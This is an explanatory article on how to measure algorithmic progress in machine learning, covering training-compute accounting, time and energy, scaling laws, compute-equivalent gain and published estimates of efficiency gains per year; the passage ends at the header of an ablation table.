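# How to measure algorithmic progress in machine learning: compute, wall-clock time, energy and stability

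## What is measured, and in which units

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods developers use to build AI models, as distinct from growth in the computing power they spend. One method is better than another if it reaches the same result with fewer resources, or a better result with the same resources. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call an algorithm two times better than another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the computation.

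Comparing finished models directly rarely isolates the effect of better algorithms, because developers change everything at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to progress in the most advanced systems: compute (the computing resources a developer uses), algorithms and data. For the most compute-intensive models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. A new model may therefore beat an old one only because it was trained with more compute and data. Measuring algorithmic progress requires measuring the resources each training run uses and judging the resulting models by a fixed standard.

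### What a training run consumes

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Current models have billions of them. During training, a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Almost all of this work consists of multiplications and additions, called floating-point operations (FLOPs). The amount of work is measured in FLOPs, and a chip's speed in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s).

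Most language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017 built from layers of large matrix multiplications. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token, and this makes the count easy. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

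C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate, and it has since become standard. The European Commission (2025) adopted it in guidelines that help developers work out whether a model falls under the EU's AI Act. One of its examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

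The formula leaves out attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. Attention needs more compute as the text gets longer, but for large models the omission is usually minor. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the short formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

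How compute is counted matters more for small models. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that this produces a large, systematic error in the FLOP counts of smaller models. The counting method also affects fitted trends. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three ways of counting compute, and the fitted exponent that links compute to performance ranges from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on which is used. Since researchers often test new methods on small models, two studies can disagree about a method's value partly because they count compute differently.

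Other architectures require different ways of counting compute. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so N is the number of active parameters. Image classifiers apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture. For these, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, multiplied the FLOPs per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it.

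If a developer does not publish parameter and token counts, outsiders can work from the hardware instead:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the training run achieves. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trains for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, training uses about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. According to Erben and colleagues, the two ways of estimating compute typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Errors of that size matter little for a method that saves 90% of the compute, but they would obscure a saving of 20%, which only a controlled experiment could establish.

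### From FLOPs to time and energy

The hardware formula, turned round, gives the duration of a run, and the duration gives the energy:

time = FLOPs ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

energy = average power × time.

Suppose a developer runs the 7.5 × 10²² FLOP example on 512 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, at 40% utilisation. Training takes about 366,000 seconds, or a little over four days. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws one kilowatt on average, the run uses about 52 megawatt-hours. At 20% utilisation, the run would take eight and a half days with the same FLOP count.

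Erben and colleagues report that utilisation usually ranges from 20% to 60% for language models. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes warm-up after restarts.

Power does not simply rise and fall with utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that when memory traffic is the bottleneck, a chip can remain busy while its utilisation, meaning useful arithmetic, drops. Calculating energy therefore requires a separate figure for power.

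These identities show why a FLOP count can miss improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that FlashAttention, a way of computing attention with less memory traffic, shortens training and saves energy without changing the FLOP count. Lower numerical precision can also shorten training without reducing the count. Chips typically perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Conversely, a method that halves the FLOPs but runs at half the utilisation saves no time.

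Buyers care about dollar cost, but it is a poor unit for isolating the contribution of algorithms. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOPs needed to match ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, had fallen tenfold. In DawnBench, a public competition, the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Better algorithms contributed to that fall in cost, but so did faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation.

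### Loss, benchmarks and scaling laws

Measuring progress also requires measuring the result. For language models, this is usually validation loss, the prediction error on text held out from training. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct token, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the correct token. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Both measures depend on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so a comparison is fair only if both models are evaluated on the same text and their results are in comparable units.

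Benchmarks score a model on tasks, such as classifying images or answering exam questions. These scores are closer to what users want, but differences between them are hard to interpret. Hernandez and Brown note that a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, although both are five points, because it removes nearly all the errors rather than fewer than half. They therefore fix the score and compare the FLOPs needed to reach it, which lets results in incompatible units be expressed as a ratio of FLOPs.

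To do this beyond the runs that someone has actually carried out, researchers use scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data or compute. The most common form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should reach a loss of about 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58.

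If the developer divides a compute budget between parameters and tokens in the best way, the formula reduces to a relation between loss and compute alone:

L = E + k × C^−γ,

where k is a constant and γ, with these figures, is about 0.154. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the loss above E. Plotted on logarithmic axes, with E subtracted, this relation is a straight line, and comparing two methods becomes a matter of comparing two lines.

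### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The standard measure of the distance between two such lines is the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues define it as the function f(C) for which a new method A′ with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of an old method A with compute C. If the old method needs 10²² FLOPs to reach some loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²¹, the gain at that point is 4. The gain can vary with C, because a method may help large runs more than small ones, so a single published multiplier is the value of f at one budget. There may be levels of performance that the old method cannot reach with any amount of compute, and f does not exist there.

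An earlier definition works in the opposite direction. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) start from a model with training compute C, add an improvement, and ask how much compute C′ the unimproved method would need to do equally well. The gain is C′/C. They applied this to techniques that developers add after the main training run. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute and still did worse, so 20 is a lower bound on the gain for those tests.

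The two definitions agree whenever the loss curves are parallel. Suppose the new method makes every FLOP worth g FLOPs of the old method:

old method: L = E + k × C^−γ

new method: L = E + k × (g × C)^−γ.

To match an old run of size C, the new method needs g times its own compute to equal C, so it needs C/g. To match a new run of size C, the old method needs g × C. Both ratios equal g. The Chinchilla constants and a gain of 4 give these figures:

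| Method | Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 10²² | 2.14 |
| New | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2.14 |
| New | 10²² | 2.05 |
| Old | 4 × 10²² | 2.05 |

The first two rows show how much less compute the new method needs to reach the old result, and the last two show how much more the old method needs to reach the new one. An improvement of only 0.09 in loss is equivalent to a factor of four in compute. If the curves are not parallel, the two comparisons give different factors. Anson Ho observes in a 2024 blog post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, that people often conflate them.

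Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. In the table, the new method's run of 10²² FLOPs has an effective compute of 4 × 10²² FLOPs, the amount the old method would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the physical compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while algorithms became about 25 times as efficient at one image-recognition task. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They call this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper because it applies a gain from one task to very different systems. OpenAI, where both worked, compared using effective compute to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a FLOP in 2019 achieved more than a FLOP in 2012.

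A saving in compute cannot be treated as extra compute when it comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a level that the stronger model has already reached. But the research group Epoch AI points out that it does not let a developer whose largest run so far is 10²⁵ FLOPs reach a new level of capability by spending another 10²⁵. Multiplying the budget by the measured saving would therefore overstate the capability that the developer could reach.

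### Why sorting is easier to measure

An older way to rank algorithms, which needs no experiments, is to work out how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Simple methods for sorting a list of n items take on the order of n² steps, while quicksort takes about n log n on average. For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps against 20 million. The result holds on any computer and for any long list.

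*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarises Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithmic progress on 113 problems. They found dramatic improvement in 14% of the problems and minimal improvement in about half. Between 30% and 43% improved at least as fast as computer hardware did under Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips.

Hernandez and Brown give two reasons why this kind of analysis is hard to apply to neural networks. First, a trained model is only ever an approximate solution, better or worse by degrees, whereas a sorted list is either correct or not. Second, there is no clear counterpart to n, because nobody has a measure of how difficult it is to recognise a dog or continue a paragraph. A theorist cannot derive the loss a new architecture will reach after 10²² FLOPs from its description, so someone has to train it to find out.

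Ho and colleagues describe a similar experiment outside machine learning, in which researchers ran 2019 software for solving logic problems on 1999 hardware, and software from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which suggests that two decades of better algorithms improved performance about as much as two decades of better hardware. The result depends on the problems in the test set, just as measurements of neural networks depend on their tasks.

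### Algorithms and software

"Algorithm" has a broader meaning here than usual. Gundlach and colleagues include the model's architecture, the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), the schedule for the size of those updates, and the division of compute between parameters and training tokens. They also include small components such as activation functions, the simple non-linear operations between a network's layers.

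Improvements in data are distinct from improvements in algorithms. A developer can reach the same benchmark score with less compute by replacing raw web pages with carefully filtered text, without changing any code. Epoch AI calls improvements from algorithms and data together "software progress", and considers the usual label, "algorithmic progress", something of a misnomer for figures that include both.

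The confusion comes from how analysts usually calculate those figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the method to the way economists estimate productivity. Economists subtract the growth explained by measured inputs from total growth in output, then attribute the remainder to better technology. Analysts likewise attribute to algorithms any improvement that extra training compute does not explain. Unless they control for data quality, this remainder includes the effect of better data. There is disagreement over whether it should, but a figure that includes this effect is not comparable with one from an experiment in which every method trains on the same text.

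### The choices behind every figure

A statement such as "algorithms have become ten times more efficient" is incomplete without a target, meaning a task and a performance threshold. The threshold alone can matter a great deal. In one analysis of image recognition reproduced in Ho's blog post, the estimated time for compute requirements to halve differed by about a factor of ten between performance levels. The task can matter even more. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT improved instruction-following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but gave no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

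A measured gain needs to be reported with both the reference method and the scale, because it may not hold for a different baseline or budget. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large models can appear to improve exponentially when compared with LSTMs, the recurrent networks common before transformers, but not at all when compared with dense transformers.

A FLOP count does not depend on the hardware, but time and energy do, so a time or energy figure means little without the type and number of chips and the numerical precision. Utilisation, the achieved FLOP/s divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s, also depends on which peak the author chooses. If a chip's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, dividing by the 8-bit peak halves the reported utilisation.

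The last choice is which parts of development to count. Most studies count only the final training run. As Hernandez and Brown acknowledge, this misses the benefit of methods that are easier to tune and overstates the benefit of those found through a long automated search. The European Commission's rules for the largest models include somewhat more. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The rules exclude failed experiments and the training of the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled.

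A model can use more compute after training than during it. In one technique from Davidson and colleagues' survey, a model writes 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. On one benchmark, this improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, and the extra training took only about 0.05% of the compute of the original run. However, each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. That is worthwhile for a developer who wants to demonstrate a capability once, but one who serves millions of users may use less compute overall by training a larger model.

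## Compute savings estimated from published models

Most published rates of algorithmic progress come from models already trained for other purposes. An analyst collects each model's release date, estimated training compute and score, then works out how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. This costs little and can cover a decade of research, including models that few others could afford to reproduce, but the analyst has to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger compute budgets afterwards.

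Researchers estimate compute savings from published models in two ways. The first holds the score fixed and tracks the least compute that reaches it. Anson Ho calls this "lines on a graph" in a February 2026 Epoch AI survey of the evidence. The second, which Ho calls "fancy statistics", fits a scaling law with a term for the date.

### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

The analyst picks a benchmark and a score, and finds the first model that reached it. After that, only record-breakers count: models that reached the score with less compute than any model before them. On a chart with time on one axis and the logarithm of compute on the other, these models should lie roughly on a falling line. If compute falls by a factor R in t months, then

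halving time = t × ln 2 ÷ ln R

yearly reduction = 2^(12 ÷ halving time).

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown compared models at a fixed score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The score was the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models, changing few hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training), and counted the FLOPs each needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the number of FLOPs needed had fallen 44-fold, which is a halving about every 16 months, or roughly 1.7× a year. Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period.

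The result depends heavily on the choice of AlexNet as the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated the halving time for five levels of ImageNet accuracy. The last column converts these halving times into yearly reductions.

| Accuracy | Halving time (months) | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
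| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The halving times differ by up to a factor of ten, and the yearly reductions differ by far more because the halving time is in the exponent. The rate of progress in the last row cannot last.

Erdil and Besiroglu's explanation for the pattern is that developers with old methods could soon have reached an easy target by spending more on compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. If the target is close to the current record, old methods might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it, so algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

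The estimate also depends on which models are included. Hernandez and Brown's target was AlexNet's accuracy, about 63%. At nearly the same target, 60%, Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is less than half of Hernandez and Brown's. Erdil and Besiroglu used results as the original papers reported them and left out re-implementations, whose reported performance they considered unreliable.

### A scaling law with a date in it

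An analyst can avoid choosing a target by fitting one formula to all the models. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers. In their formula, accuracy depends on "effective" compute and "effective" data, each of which rises with the physical amount used and with the number of years since 2012. If dating a model one year later improves its predicted accuracy as much as doubling its compute would, then algorithms are doubling the value of compute every year.

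"Algorithmic progress in computer vision" estimated that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Halving every nine months is a reduction of about 2.5× a year, while halving every 25 months is a reduction of 1.4× a year. Nearly all the improvement came from better use of compute. The estimated improvement in the use of data was small and could have been zero.

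Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their rate is faster than Hernandez and Brown's. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy was a low target. The second is that the re-implemented older models benefited from modern libraries for running neural networks on graphics chips. The second reason is weaker, because a faster library shortens a training run without reducing its FLOP count.

Ho and colleagues adapted the approach to language models in 2024. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let both of its error terms shrink with time:

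L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀)).

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. Two new constants, α_year and β_year, describe how fast each error term shrinks per year if the numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) stay the same. The other symbols mean the same as in the original law.

Better algorithms in this formula have the same effect as a larger model and a larger dataset. A model with N parameters in year Y performs as if it had

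N_eff = N × e^((α_year / α) × (Y − Y₀))

parameters in the reference year, and the same holds for data. The doubling times follow directly:

T_N = (α / α_year) × ln 2 for effective parameters

T_D = (β / β_year) × ln 2 for effective data.

Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up, so the doubling time T_C for effective compute satisfies

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8.

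Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, drawn from Wikipedia, and the Penn Treebank, a long-established collection of text. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the information the formula needs. To keep a few papers from dominating, the main analysis used at most three models from each, which removed about 50 of these.

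"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared around 90 versions of its formula by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well a fit to the rest predicted that model's result. The chosen version omits irreducible loss because the data were insufficient to estimate it reliably. It accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the yearly factor could be from 1.8 to 6.3. People often round the estimate to 3×, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives it as 2× to 6×.

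This interval understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the chance that the chosen formula is wrong. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions that predicted best, the central estimate changed little, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6× to 256× per year. In his survey, Ho reports a later recalculation with updated data that gives 1.5× to 64× per year around the same central estimate.

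A moderate yearly rate compounds to a very large total over long periods. Ho and colleagues calculated that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They warn against relying on the 22,000-fold figure because no comparison in their data shows a gain even half that large. Gundlach and colleagues later trained models with old and new methods and traced most of such totals to a few changes whose benefit grows with scale.

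The method is also poor at isolating single inventions. Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer and estimated that it was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. Hernandez and Brown had compared a transformer with an older network on English-to-French translation and found a 61-fold compute saving. The data also did not show clearly whether progress had sped up. Estimated progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the difference was small with other cutoff years.

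### Differences between laboratories

In Ho and colleagues' formula, the date alone determines the quality of a developer's methods. Two laboratories that publish models on the same day, with the same number of parameters and training tokens, should therefore reach the same loss. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this rules out one company having better algorithms than another, or than a university group.

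Developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, so these differences can bias the estimates as well as add noise. Suppose two laboratories release models in the same year. One uses data twice as efficiently and trains on half as much as the other, and both reach the same loss. An analyst who cannot see the difference in efficiency would conclude that doubling the data does not reduce the loss.

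The fitted value of β would then be too small. The date term would include part of the improvement that came from larger datasets, making β_year too large. The estimated rate of progress in the use of data is β_year / β, so both errors raise it. If the laboratories with better methods also use more data, both errors reverse and the estimate is too low.

Whitfill considers it plausible that the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality is positive or negative. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a firm with better algorithms can win with a modest dataset and has less reason to pay for a larger one.

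Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. They estimate β at around 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that change the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed. If selection explains the whole difference, their estimate of the rate is about nine times too high.

The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses Ho and colleagues' central estimate as a continuous growth rate of 0.99 a year, or 2.7× a year. A ninth of 0.99 is 0.11, which is equivalent to about 12% a year. At that rate, compute requirements would take more than six years to halve.

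Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass. It covers only the data term, and the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from their study. When he set true progress at 45% a year, the estimate was 93% if better algorithms were paired with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% if they were paired with larger ones (+0.5). The figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, but a bias of this kind could easily exceed the published confidence interval. Ho, a co-author of the 2024 study, calls the objection potentially devastating.

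One remedy is to estimate the differences between developers directly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did so with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their formula is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β_c × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder,

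where y is the model's score as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which rises more steadily with the logarithm of compute than the score itself does. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures lasting advantages of one company, such as better data, fine-tuning or engineering. The remainder is specific to each model.

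Mertens and colleagues convert an effect into compute by asking how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Between the first period in the data (late 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), they found that shared progress raised the log-odds by about 0.69, which doubles the odds. This is equivalent to using 10^(0.69 / 0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute. The midpoints of these periods are about 19 months apart, so the yearly rate is roughly 3.5×.

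Compute efficiency differed more between developers than it had improved across the whole field. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. These factors include gains from training on carefully chosen data or on the outputs of stronger models, so they do not measure the effect of algorithms alone.

The shared rate is close to Ho and colleagues' 3×, which is some reassurance that their estimate was not nine times too high. The comparison is loose, though, because the period, the test and the kinds of improvement differ. The developer effects also don't fully remove Whitfill's problem, because they capture only a company's average advantage. Models from the same company varied widely: after adjusting for compute and date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If a company trains its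 better recipes at systematically larger or smaller scales, the estimates will still be biased.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Estimates for recent models face another difficulty. Most benchmarks now stop being informative within a year or two, because the best models approach a perfect score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

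score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. On the resulting capability scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

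C_m = k × ln F + b.

In this formula, k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b, now a property of the model, measures the quality of its methods and data. Algorithmic progress is the rise in b over time.

To keep improvements in methods from affecting their estimate of k, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes within families that share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

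Twelve models determine k in this calculation, and the result is very sensitive to it. With the value for Llama 2, 0.20, the same rise in b would mean 4.4× a year. With the value for Llama 3.1, 0.12, it would mean 12×. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried other calculations on the same data:

| Calculation | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
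|---|---|---|
| k from the three families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from the three families, models with the highest b | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Fixed levels of capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

The 2.7× estimate is probably too low. Models with more compute also tended to have better methods, so estimating k from all models attributes some of the methods' gains to compute. The regression in the fourth row has a related problem, since it has to separate the effects of compute and better methods, which rose together.

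The last row applies the fixed-score method to the new scale, and a single pair of models can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month for a year, the total reduction would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

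The comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 may reflect how much compute xAI used more than any discovery made that month. It still helps in estimating how soon others can match Grok 4 with less compute. That depends on catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models developers can build with a given amount of compute.

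Analysts can observe catch-up progress directly, because newer models have matched older ones using less compute. To express frontier progress as a compute saving, they need to know how much compute older methods would have required to match today's best models. Nobody carried out those training runs, so the answer depends on extrapolating a scaling law.

Catching up could be faster than advancing the frontier because a follower can train on the stronger model's outputs, knows that the goal is achievable, and may be able to read how the leader did it. But if extra compute brings little benefit at the frontier, a better method there may replace a vast amount of compute, so frontier progress could be faster when measured in compute.

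Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. From January 2023 to the end of their data, the compute that major developers needed to reach this score fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. At the frontier, by contrast, they compared the top model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with that of the last, GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute, and this increase alone could account for the entire improvement in the score.

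The 7.5-fold gain from shared progress also applied at the frontier, but physical compute grew far more there, by a factor of 5,000. Together, they increased effective compute 37,500-fold, and physical compute accounted for about four-fifths of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

The highest well-known estimate is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that earlier models have already reached. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of capability levels, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them. He then averaged the results,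 weighting the levels by his own judgement, and found that the compute needed fell by about 60× a year, or halved every two months. The median across levels was 16× a year.

Several differences from the 2024 study push the figure up. Scher's scores reflect post-training, the training that follows the main run, while Ho and colleagues looked only at the main run. He also kept distilled models, reasoning that a developer trying to catch up can use distillation. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute.

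One critic objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models. The critic argued that the developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used a great deal of compute to make up for weak algorithms. Later models could easily match them with less compute, so the resulting rate would not describe how fast anyone could catch up with a more efficient leader. Scher repeated the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from about 60× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that these models were not the main cause of the high rate, but considered the drop in the average large given that only two models had been removed.

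The median is therefore the safer figure, although the individual levels still range from about 2× to 30,000× a year. Two other problems are that newer developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks in the index, and that newer models tend to use more compute on each answer, which offsets some of the saving in training compute. Taking other evidence into account, Scher's best guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

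Catch-up progress is often more relevant to regulation than frontier progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. It argues that any legal threshold based on training compute would have to keep falling, until dangerous models need so little compute that governments can no longer monitor it. Forecasts of what the largest laboratories will build next need the frontier rate, because using the catch-up rate could greatly overstate their progress.

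### A best guess of 10× a year

In a February 2026 survey of these estimates for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that the total training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He adds that the numbers might change from one day to the next. Across the studies he reviewed, the error bars run from about 1.1× to 300×.

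His guess is higher than the 2024 study's 3× partly because that study excluded post-training. According to a 2025 Epoch AI analysis, training models to reason at length before answering by itself gave roughly a tenfold compute saving on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so nobody has been able to fit a reliable trend.

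Estimates vary widely, mainly because data is missing. Many developers do not disclose training compute, and few benchmarks remain useful long enough to compare models several years apart. Analysts must then either fit a line to a handful of models or use a formula whose assumptions may be wrong. If developers optimise for popular benchmarks, progress would also look faster than it is.

Ho argues for a rate of at least several times a year, based on agreement between different methods and on individual comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Allowing for how scores rise with compute, he estimates the improvement at 2× to 5× a year. Applying Whitfill's factor of nine gives a rate of 12% a year, which would amount to less than a doubling over those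 five years and is hard to reconcile with this comparison. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the studies use overlapping data and most assume that gains do not depend on scale.

Ho also doubts that new algorithms explain the high figures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had grown 10× a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. He does not think the two architectures look different enough to explain such a gain. He suspects that much of the gap comes from better training data, along with a few older inventions that became more valuable as training runs grew.

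## Compute savings measured by retraining old and new methods

Unlike comparisons of published models, retraining can show which inventions saved compute and whether they would have saved as much on a smaller compute budget. A researcher trains one model with an old method and another with a new one on the same text, then compares the FLOPs each needs to reach the same loss. Researchers usually do this by ablation, which means reverting one component of a modern model to its older form, retraining, and measuring how much more compute the model needs to reach that loss. Because the researcher controls everything else, Whitfill's objection about hidden differences between laboratories does not apply. However, few researchers can afford dozens of large training runs, which limits the scale of these experiments.

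In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues used this approach to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain estimated in the 2024 study of published language models. The figures below come from the paper's current version. Earlier versions gave totals above 20,000×, which still appear in some later works.

### Reverting one component at a time

The ablations use a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, trained on 20 tokens per parameter from C4, a collection of web text. Gundlach and colleagues tried three learning rates for each variant, and more if the best one was not the default. They compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. This is an easy target, equivalent to assigning the correct token a typical probability of about 0.5%.

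| Change | What it affects | Compute saving |
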